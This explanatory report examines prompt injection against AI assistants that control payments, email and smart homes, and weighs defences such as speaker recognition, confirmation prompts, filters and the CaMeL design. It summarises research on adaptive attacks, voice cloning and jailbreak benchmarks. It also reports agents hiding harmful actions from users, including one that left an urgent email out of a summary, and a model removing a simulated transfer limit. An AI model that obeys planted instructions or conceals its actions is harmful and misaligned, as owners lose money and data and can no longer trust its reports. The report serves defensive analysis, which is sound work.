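Card payments usually give customers more protection. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks have gone further than federal law requires by removing customers' liability for unauthorised transactions, and that they let customers dispute charges. Being able to dispute a charge would be useful if the laptop never arrived. Merchants help pay for these protections through the fees on each transaction.

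An agent looking for the lowest price might avoid those fees by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, or by some other method. The association warns that these newer systems may not offer the same protection, and that federal law may not cover some cryptocurrency payments. An attacker would have a reason to make the agent pay this way, because the victim would find it harder to recover the money. The association represents banks that earn card fees, so it benefits from this comparison, but the risk to the customer is still plausible.

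### The European rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication when a customer accesses their payment account online, makes an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that could carry a risk of fraud. The customer must supply at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a registered phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The two must be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other.

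For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, and the customer must be able to see both. If an injected command changes the payee after the customer has approved the payment, the approval no longer works. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer approves a transfer. These rules would probably stop the transfer in the earlier example if the bank showed the details in its own app and the owner read them. They would offer less protection if the assistant could operate the phone, read its messages and enter the password, because it would then control both the phone and the password, which are supposed to be independent checks.

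A bank may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until they add up to €100 or there have been five in a row. It may also skip the check for payments to recipients on a trusted list the customer has approved. An attacker could therefore use injected commands to make a few small payments, but that would earn little from each victim.

A bank in the EU must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that giving an assistant a password was grossly negligent. But if the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The European rules therefore give banks a clearer reason to require it than the American rules do.

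### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

The banks' security argument is sound. Nobody has found a reliable way to stop a model from following planted instructions, and a bank can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's. If an agent moves money somewhere the customer can't trace, the customer will probably ask the bank for help, whoever is legally liable. Albu says US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

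The banks also have a lot of money at stake. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that the average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an assistant could automatically move spare cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

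A ban on payments by agents would prevent both theft and the loss of these deposits, so it's impossible to tell from the ban alone which worries the banks more. A better test would be whether banks let agents transfer money between accounts in the customer's own name. An attacker would gain little from such a transfer unless they also controlled the receiving account, while the customer could get a better interest rate. A bank concerned only with theft could allow these transfers and check the account holder's name.

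Data intermediaries and financial technology companies had accused banks of protecting their own control well before this dispute. Banking associations sued in 2024 to block a federal rule that would have made banks share customers' data for free. In 2025 JPMorgan told intermediaries it would charge them for access, and Plaid agreed to pay. Industry groups for the newer companies argued that such fees would hold back competitors and that the data belonged to customers. Read-only links address part of that complaint, but only if banks keep them open and affordable.

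AI companies can also argue that an agent is just a customer's tool. In November 2025, when Amazon tried to stop Perplexity's shopping agent from using Amazon's store, Perplexity said that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user. For a bank, the weakness of this argument is that an agent might start following instructions from a web page, which a customer normally wouldn't do. An AI company that makes this argument will also find it harder to disclaim responsibility when its tool fails.

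The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, has long argued that federal law should also protect people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. If Congress adopted that approach, a victim's refund would depend much less on whether giving an agent access counted as authorisation. Representative Sam Liccardo called in October for strict safety standards for agents that can use bank accounts, in a post that appears in LampLighter's *Bank of America* (2026), a thread on the forum Drudge Retort. He wanted Congress to decide who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. The Consumer Bankers Association thought new laws were unlikely soon and suggested that the industry write shared rules, as the card networks had done.

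### Reports of actual theft

The reports by Mills, Albu and Keverenge describe unapproved access and worried banks, but none of them describes a theft by prompt injection through an assistant. Mills doesn't mention prompt injection. The agents that seemed to act without instructions are not good evidence of prompt injection either, since ordinary errors could explain their actions.

The closest evidence comes from experiments. Esposito and colleagues made an Echo buy products with their own Amazon account, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, a model removed a simulated limit on bank transfers. Neither experiment took money from a victim's bank account. A real theft might be hard to recognise, because the bank would have a record of a valid login and a payment, the owner would probably think the assistant had made a mistake, and the email that caused it might look like ordinary spam.

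## Speaker recognition, confirmation and other defences

A bank often can't tell an injected payment from a genuine one, so the assistant has to stop the attack before the payment reaches the bank. It can check who is speaking, ask the owner to approve an action, try to recognise malicious instructions, or limit what the model can do with untrusted content.

### Speaker recognition

To enrol, the owner says a few phrases and the software turns the recordings into a list of numbers that describes the voice. When someone makes a request, the software produces a new list and scores how similar the two lists are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software accepts the speaker as the owner.

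No threshold works perfectly, because the owner sounds different with a cold or from across the room, and some other people sound like the owner. Suppose a company tests a speaker with 1,000 requests from the owner and 1,000 from other people, and gets these results:

| Threshold | Other people accepted | Owner rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 (3%) | 10 (1%) |
| 0.60 | 5 (0.5%) | 40 (4%) |
| 0.70 | 1 (0.1%) | 150 (15%) |

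Speaker recognition can accept the wrong person (a false acceptance) or reject the owner (a false rejection). Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 blocks 29 more requests from other people but makes the owner repeat 140 more. That might be reasonable for a door lock, but few people would tolerate it for playing music.

#### Cloned voices

A strict threshold gives much less protection against a copy of the owner's voice. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a system to accept only one impostor in 10,000. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The system accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the cloned speech from the three programs.

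The researchers trained this system themselves on public recordings, although the paper's abstract refers to commercial systems, so the results don't show how often Siri or Alexa would accept a clone. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2023 attack that used altered recordings instead of clones and fooled commercial speaker recognition, including Microsoft Azure's, in up to 89.3% of attempts.

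One of the three programs can work with 30 seconds to two minutes of speech, so an attacker may not need 20 minutes. A partner or colleague could easily record a sample that short, and a stranger might find enough in the owner's online videos.

Software that detects synthetic speech could add a second check. The best detector in the same study had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three programs it had trained on. This is the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech. The rate rose to 24.84% on a set that included speech from eight other programs. Background noise also raised it, from 0.83% to 16.24%, though training on noisy recordings reduced that to 2.55%. A detector in a kitchen speaker would need training on noisy recordings, and would still encounter speech from new cloning programs it had not trained on.

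#### Commands the owner never speaks

Speaker recognition should still stop most commands from television advertisements and from visitors who haven't cloned the owner's voice. But even a perfect recogniser couldn't stop a command in an email that the owner asks the assistant to read, because the command arrives as text and there is no voice to check.

### Asking the owner to confirm

Confirmation can stop commands from any source, because the assistant asks about the action itself. How well it works depends on how the owner answers and whether they know what they are approving.

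A spoken "yes" is the weakest form of confirmation. In the Echo attacks, the attackers played a recorded "yes", and in Yair's attacks on Gemini, the owner said "yes" without knowing what the question was.

A spoken PIN is better because the attacker has to know it. With a random four-digit PIN and a limit of three guesses, an attacker has a 0.03% chance of finding it. But anyone in the room can overhear the PIN, and a malicious skill can prompt the owner for it. A PIN also doesn't show what the owner meant to approve, since someone who thinks they are confirming a grocery order would say the same four digits that authorise a bank transfer.

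Approval on an unlocked screen solves more of these problems. The owner unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or face scan, reads the action, recipient and amount, and presses a button, which an attacker who controls only sound can't do. As with bank payments, the model must not be able to alter what the screen shows. But the owner needs a free hand and time to read, which a driver doesn't have.

People also approve things out of habit. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied millions of browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33% of theirs. These results come from browsers rather than voice assistants, but they show that many people continue past warnings and suggest that a warning's design makes a large difference. An assistant that asks for confirmation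 before setting every timer or switching on every light will probably teach its owner to say yes without listening. Confirmation should work better if the assistant saves it for actions that could be harmful or hard to undo.

Owners can't count on noticing an attack afterwards either. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which entrants generally had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read, then left it out of the summary.

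### Filters and model training

Filters, such as the classifiers Google added to Gemini, check incoming content for malicious instructions. Developers can also train the assistant's own model to ignore instructions in emails, web pages and other tool output. Both methods rely on a model to judge whether text contains instructions it should block or ignore, so an attacker can keep rewriting the text until the model misjudges it.

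Many developers test their defences only against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their software repeatedly proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve it. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

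Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks more than 90% of the time. Two methods that emphasise the user's request let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%.

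Nassi and colleagues proposed running each request twice, with and without the outside data. A defence called MELON also runs the model twice, but it keeps the data in both runs and replaces the user's request with a harmless one in the second. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the data probably caused it. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON in 95% of trials by telling the model to ignore the malicious instruction if it was only summarising a file. This wouldn't directly defeat the proposal by Nassi and colleagues, because an instruction in the data can't affect a run that leaves the data out. But their proposal would have trouble with requests whose correct answer depends on the data.

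These attackers had advantages that someone targeting a stranger's phone would probably lack, including a lot of computing power and, in attacks on filters, access to the detector's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker far fewer advantages. A language model had six rounds to rewrite an injection and received only each version's success rate. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

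The rewritten attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard running, they succeeded in 54% of trials when the user left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, and in 17% when the user specified the action and all its details. People often speak to assistants in short, loose phrases, so "deal with my messages" may be a riskier request than "read me my messages".

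#### Newer models

The newest models resist injection much better, even without a separate filter. In the 2026 competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entrants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually wouldn't.

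The security firm Gray Swan turned attacks from these competitions into a benchmark. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against the model with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against the most resistant rival model and between 24% and 53% against most rivals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which the system card warns can create a false sense of security.

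A defence that usually stops a single attack can fail when the attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports better results for the later Claude Opus 5 on a different test. Attacks on it as a browsing agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without added protection and in none of 129 scenarios with it.

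An attacker can also target many people once each. At a success rate of 0.1%, a message sent to a million assistants would hijack about 1,000 of them. These tests used text, code and screens, so they provide little evidence about commands hidden in sound. The best-tested defences against hidden commands are the attention-based detector for altered recordings and the software that separates overlapping voices, but attackers got past both in some trials.

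#### Can anyone fix prompt injection completely?

Despite the lower failure rates, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Google has written much the same. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

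He does think developers can reduce the damage. They can log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may reveal the attack. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to unlock the owner's door, so the assistant shouldn't be able to unlock it while reading the stranger's email.

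### CaMeL: separating the plan from the content

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", applies a similar idea in more detail. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL's parts work together.

A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never reads the untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and extracts the information the plan needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks both against a set of rules before each tool call.

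Suppose Bob has sent the owner a message with the address of a restaurant, and the owner says, "Email Bob the address in his last message." The privileged model might write this plan:

```
message = get_last_message(from = "Bob")
address = extract("street address", message)
send_email(to = contacts["Bob"], body = address)
```

The software fetches the message and labels it as untrusted, with Bob and the owner as its permitted readers. The quarantined model finds the street address, which inherits those labels. Bob's email address comes from the owner's contacts, so the software treats it as trusted.

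Before sending the email, the software checks that the recipient comes from a trusted source and has permission to read the contents. Both conditions hold, so it sends the email.

Suppose someone has broken into Bob's account and added an instruction to forward the owner's bank emails to another address. That instruction never reaches the privileged model. The quarantined model might follow it, but it can't search the mailbox or send anything. The most it can do is return the wrong street address, which might send Bob to the wrong restaurant.

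The rules matter more if the owner says, "Email my tax return to the address in Bob's last message." The plan takes the recipient's address from the message, so the intruder could substitute their own. Separating the two models wouldn't prevent the theft, because the plan would still be what the owner asked for. Under the rules, the software would block the email because the address came from an untrusted source, but a developer could make it ask the owner instead.

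*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with these rules on and off. In one group of tests, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials with the rules off, and CaMeL blocked every attack with them on. An attack even changed the agent's actions when its task was to read a file and follow the instructions inside. The privileged model wrote a plan that would run whichever tool the file named, so without the rules the file's author effectively controlled the agent.

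Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before any tool runs. The check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a particular action. In a home, a developer could use it to reject any plan that unlocks the door before asking the owner. If a plan fails, the privileged model gets an explanation and can try to write a better plan.

#### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's security comes at the cost of completing fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported a small loss, with CaMeL completing 77% of tasks in a standard benchmark and an undefended system completing 84%. Later tests found a much larger one. Ma and colleagues used three of the benchmark's task groups and mostly smaller models:

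| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Highest attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% |

All the successful attacks came from the travel tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* explains that in the original CaMeL tests, one apparent success on these tasks was the agent quoting a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counted as an attack. Some of the successes in the table may have the same cause.

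*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The adaptations may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed, and weaker models may also write worse plans. Still, few people would keep an assistant that failed at half of what they asked, so a company might use CaMeL only for requests that involve payments, locks or private data.

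#### What CaMeL would need for speech

CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. When someone types a request, the software can separate the typed words from text in an email. A microphone records the owner, the television and an attacker in the next seat as one signal. If the privileged model takes in that sound directly, the attacker's words become part of the trusted request, and the model may write a plan that does what the attacker wants.

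A version for speech would therefore need to identify the owner's words before planning begins. It could separate the voices, check which one belongs to the owner, and pass only a transcript of that voice to the privileged model. But voice separation sometimes blocks harmless requests, and speaker recognition might accept a cloned voice. If the assistant wasn't sure who had spoken, it could treat the words as untrusted or show the plan on a screen for approval.

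Recordings that the owner uploads are easier to handle, because the software could treat every upload as untrusted and send it only to the quarantined model. An AudioHijack recording might then produce a false transcript, but it couldn't make the assistant email the owner's calendar. In the systems that AudioHijack targeted, the model that plans also received the recording.

A false transcript can still do harm if a later step depends on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In its tests, one model checked the screenshot and another checked the underlying web page, but small changes to an image got past both. Altered sound might deceive two speech models in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this with CaMeL.

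CaMeL also can't stop an assistant from reading out false information. If the owner asked for new messages, the plan would contain no step for opening a window, so Yair's attack on the windows should fail. But the quarantined model could still output a fake message from the owner's manager. To prevent that, ordinary software would have to take the sender's name directly from the notification.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

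Companies have so far mostly chosen for themselves which of these defences to install. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will set minimum security requirements for connected products, including smart speakers. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

The reporting duty covers severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about one, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also applies to products already on sale. It probably would not cover an attack that researchers have demonstrated only on their own devices, as in Yair's work on Gemini.

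From December 2027, manufacturers must design products with security that suits the risks. They must also sell them "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Because the regulation ties this requirement to an assessment of each product's risks, regulators will probably expect companies to fix specific known attacks and limit the damage from others. Read literally, though, the requirement could rule out any assistant built on a language model, since such models are known to be open to prompt injection.

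Home assistants face closer scrutiny than most products. The Act's list of "important" products, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex III*, includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" alongside smart door locks and security cameras. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories* explains that being on this list affects how much testing and documentation a product needs, and whether an outside body has to assess it. The category depends on a product's main function, so a smart speaker built around Alexa should qualify as a home assistant, but a phone probably wouldn't, even if its assistant can also unlock the front door.

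## How spoken injection differs from typed injection

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to email its owner's calendar to an outside address, and the assistant has permission to read the calendar and send mail. The attacker could type the command into the owner's chat, write it in an email, play it aloud near the owner's phone, or alter a recording so that the assistant acts as if it had received the command.

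If any of these attacks works, the calendar is sent in a message from the owner's account, so a copy will probably stay in the sent folder. An approval screen showing the recipient would help against all four. The table compares what else the attacker needs, what evidence shows how the command arrived, and which other defence is most useful.

| Delivery | What the attacker needs | What the owner perceives | Evidence of how the command arrived | Most useful other defence |
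|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed into the chat | The owner's unlocked device or login | Nothing, if they are away | The request in the chat history | A screen lock and a secure login |
| Written in an email | The owner's email address | Perhaps an odd summary | The attacker's email | Keeping the email's text away from the model that plans actions |
| Played in the room | Usually a loudspeaker within a few metres, at the right moment | A voice, a noise or nothing, then perhaps a spoken reply | At most a saved recording or transcript | Speaker recognition or voice separation |
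| Hidden in a recording | The internals of the model or a close relative, and a way to get the file to the assistant | A slight echo, then a strange reply | The file, although its transcript may look normal | Blocking tools while the model handles the file |

Email looks like the most practical of the four attacks. Someone holding the owner's unlocked phone can read the calendar directly, so they hardly need the assistant. For the other two attacks, the attacker must either be near the victim or have technical knowledge of the model, while an email address is easy to find.

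### What changes when the command is sound

An attacker can reach a device with sound without needing an account or an address. Liu and colleagues point out that a microphone picks up its surroundings without the user doing anything, whereas text usually enters an assistant because the user opens or requests it. But sound doesn't persist, so a played command has to coincide with a wake word or an open microphone, while an email can wait in the mailbox for weeks until the owner asks for a summary.

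The attacker can be elsewhere as long as a loudspeaker near the device plays the command. Burger King's advertisement reached smart speakers in many homes at once through televisions, though anyone in the room could hear it.

A voice also carries some evidence of who is speaking, which typed words lack, although the account they come from may provide it. Current models make poor use of the evidence in a voice. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with recordings in which one person told the model a secret, and then either that person or an impostor asked for it. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 77.2% of its decisions correct in English, but it still told impostors the secret in about 36% of their attempts. Most of the open models did little better than guessing. A cloned voice would make it harder to tell an impostor from the real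 speaker.

Two people can speak at the same time, whereas a model receives written words one after another. In another *VoxSafeBench* test, one voice asked something harmless, such as the weather forecast, while a second voice underneath asked how to pick a lock. The models gave unsafe answers to only about 5–15% of these recordings. But in 47–82% of those failures, depending on the model, the same model handled the hidden request safely when it was played alone, so the overlap had apparently weakened its safeguards. The hidden voices asked for harmful information, not tool calls, so the test doesn't measure how often a second voice could get an assistant to send out a calendar.

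If an assistant converts speech to text first, its developer can filter the transcript exactly as they would filter an email. A model that takes in sound directly produces no transcript, and making one separately wouldn't reveal an AudioHijack command. Transcribing a spoken command also discards the voice, which leaves no evidence of who was speaking unless separate software checks that first.

Finally, someone reading a suspicious reply can scroll back and reread it. A listener has to remember what the assistant said, often while it waits for an answer, as Gemini did in SafeBreach's attacks. The assistant's app may keep a written history, but someone who heard nothing odd has no reason to check it.

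### What stays the same

Commands hidden in an email or an altered recording exploit the model's failure to separate instructions from data. A command played aloud in the room exploits a related weakness, since the assistant can interpret a request without verifying that the speaker is authorized to make it.

Many attacks on voice assistants use text instead of the attacker's voice. In the calendar and notification attacks on Gemini, the attacker's command arrived as text, and the owner's question made Gemini load it. Filtering sound would not stop such an attack. It also suits the attacker because they can send the text from anywhere, as with any typed injection, and the victim may hear only the result.

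The models in *VoxSafeBench* were also much less likely to refuse an unsafe instruction when it appeared in a tool's output than when the user gave it. An assistant that refuses unsafe spoken requests could therefore still follow unsafe instructions in the messages it fetches.

### The same words as text and as speech

Researchers can test whether models obey written or spoken commands more readily only by giving the same model the same words in both forms. *Render Before Reading* reports the experiment closest to the calendar attack. The researchers planted instructions to call a tool in documents, then asked models questions about the documents. The models received each document either as text or as synthetic speech without a transcript. An attack succeeded if the model called the tool the attacker had chosen, regardless of the details it gave the tool.

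The test combined four reading tasks, 14 malicious goals and seven ways of wording the attack, for 392 trials with typed instructions and 392 with spoken ones. Both models obeyed typed instructions far more often. GPT-Audio mini obeyed in about 107 typed trials and five spoken ones, and Qwen3.5 Omni plus in about 198 typed trials and 62 spoken ones. Qwen's typed figure might have been higher if its service had not rejected one of the seven wordings before the model saw it.

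The models still understood much of the speech. GPT-Audio mini, for example, completed 91.3% of the users' reading tasks when the documents were spoken and contained an attack. The paper's explanation is that developers teach models to follow instructions mainly through written examples, while the models learn to transcribe or describe sounds and pictures.

An experiment with images supports this explanation. The researchers trained three models on harmless instructions that appeared as images. The models were then 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow malicious instructions in images, although the training included no attacks.

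This makes the result less reassuring for voice assistants. Owners give them commands by speaking, so developers have probably trained them to obey speech. In the experiment, the user's request was typed and only the document was spoken. If both were spoken, the model could no longer use that difference to tell which words to obey. The advantage might shrink or disappear, especially for a command played in the room.

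Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, found a smaller and less consistent difference. They asked models multiple-choice questions about videos and planted the same wrong answer in the typed prompt, in speech added to the soundtrack, or in text on the screen. These are the shares of questions on which each model gave the planted answer:

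| Model | Typed in the prompt | Spoken | Shown on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |

Typed words had more influence than speech on three of the four models, but less on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the planted answer 9.5% of the time without any attack, and speech added about 34 percentage points to that rate. The speech was also prominent, since the researchers doubled its volume and repeated it throughout each video. The study tested whether the words could change an answer, which is easier than getting a model to send an email.

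#### Tests of jailbreaks only

Most other comparisons measure whether a model will answer harmful requests, and in these speech tends to work slightly better than text. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with 246 plain harmful requests, which succeeded on average 21.5% of the time as speech and 17.0% as text. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 0.96% of typed requests and 6.92% of the same requests spoken in a neutral voice. Typhoon-audio failed to refuse 56.35% of the typed requests and 84.23% of the spoken ones.

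Tone can make a spoken attack more effective. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), converting written jailbreaks to neutral speech raised their success by 3–5%, and an authoritative delivery raised it by a further 10–20%. Still, the words seem to matter more than the voice. An urgent tone made almost no difference to plain harmful requests, with GPT-4o Realtime answering 1.0% of them in a neutral voice and 1.6% in an urgent one. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) also found that written jailbreaks read aloud by a computer often matched or beat methods designed for audio.

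Whether spoken or typed attacks succeed more often also depends on the model. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of typed English jailbreaks and 47.7% of spoken ones, while Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% of the typed ones and 63.3% of the spoken ones. Peng and colleagues suspect that two of their models resist spoken attacks only because they understand speech badly, and Chen and Ghadiyaram suspect the same of one of theirs. If so, better speech recognition would remove that protection.

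These results are compatible with the injection tests. *Render Before Reading* argues that, for images, refusing harmful content and following an instruction are separate behaviours, and that both can be weaker than they are with text. A model might therefore be less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is spoken, and also less likely to obey a command it hears in a document. Emailing a calendar is an ordinary task that a model has no general reason to refuse, so the injection tests are the better guide to that attack.

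*VoxSafeBench* tested the handling of private data more directly by giving models requests that contained a credential, such as an account number or password, and asking them to repeat, format, check or save it. A safe reply would leave the credential out. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it in 23.9% of replies to typed requests and 77.7% of replies to clear speech. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse with speech, but the other five models that could take both forms did slightly better. The result shows that a safeguard that usually works in a text chat can fail when the user speaks, though it doesn't demonstrate theft, because the requests already contained the credential.

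### Evidence of real use

Typed injection leaves text that researchers can search for. In a 2026 study of public web pages, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place and had people check the results. Most initial matches were harmless, often because the page was explaining prompt injection.

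Most of the real injections Google found were pranks, experiments or attempts to influence search results. Only a few were attempts to steal data, and one of those was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. A few sites contained commands for an assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought the commands were too simple to succeed.

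In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Website operators had added about 81% of these. Searches of two other databases brought the total to about 15,400. The most common type was an instruction to return random numbers, and many others were meant to detect bots or keep them from using a site's content. Much of this is the work of website owners trying to keep AI systems away rather than criminals seeking personal data.

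The injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues tried them on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint published real examples of injections in the same week as Google, and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes web-based attacks observed in real use. But the two large scans searched public pages for known phrases, so they would miss an injection with unusual wording. They also couldn't cover private emails, where an attacker after someone's calendar would be more likely to put an injection.

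There appears to be no publicly documented criminal case of acoustic injection. The best-known incidents outside the laboratory are the dollhouse broadcast, which was an accident, and Burger King's advertisement, which was a publicity stunt. Researchers carried out the ultrasonic, laser and AudioHijack attacks.

The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it might seem, because nobody can search the sounds played in people's homes. If a stranger's command reached an assistant, it might look like a normal request in the log, and the owner would probably assume the assistant had misheard. Still, a thief has little reason to sit beside one victim with an ultrasonic loudspeaker when they can email thousands of people from another country. Acoustic injection makes more sense for someone who is already close to the victim and wants that person's calendar, such as a controlling partner.
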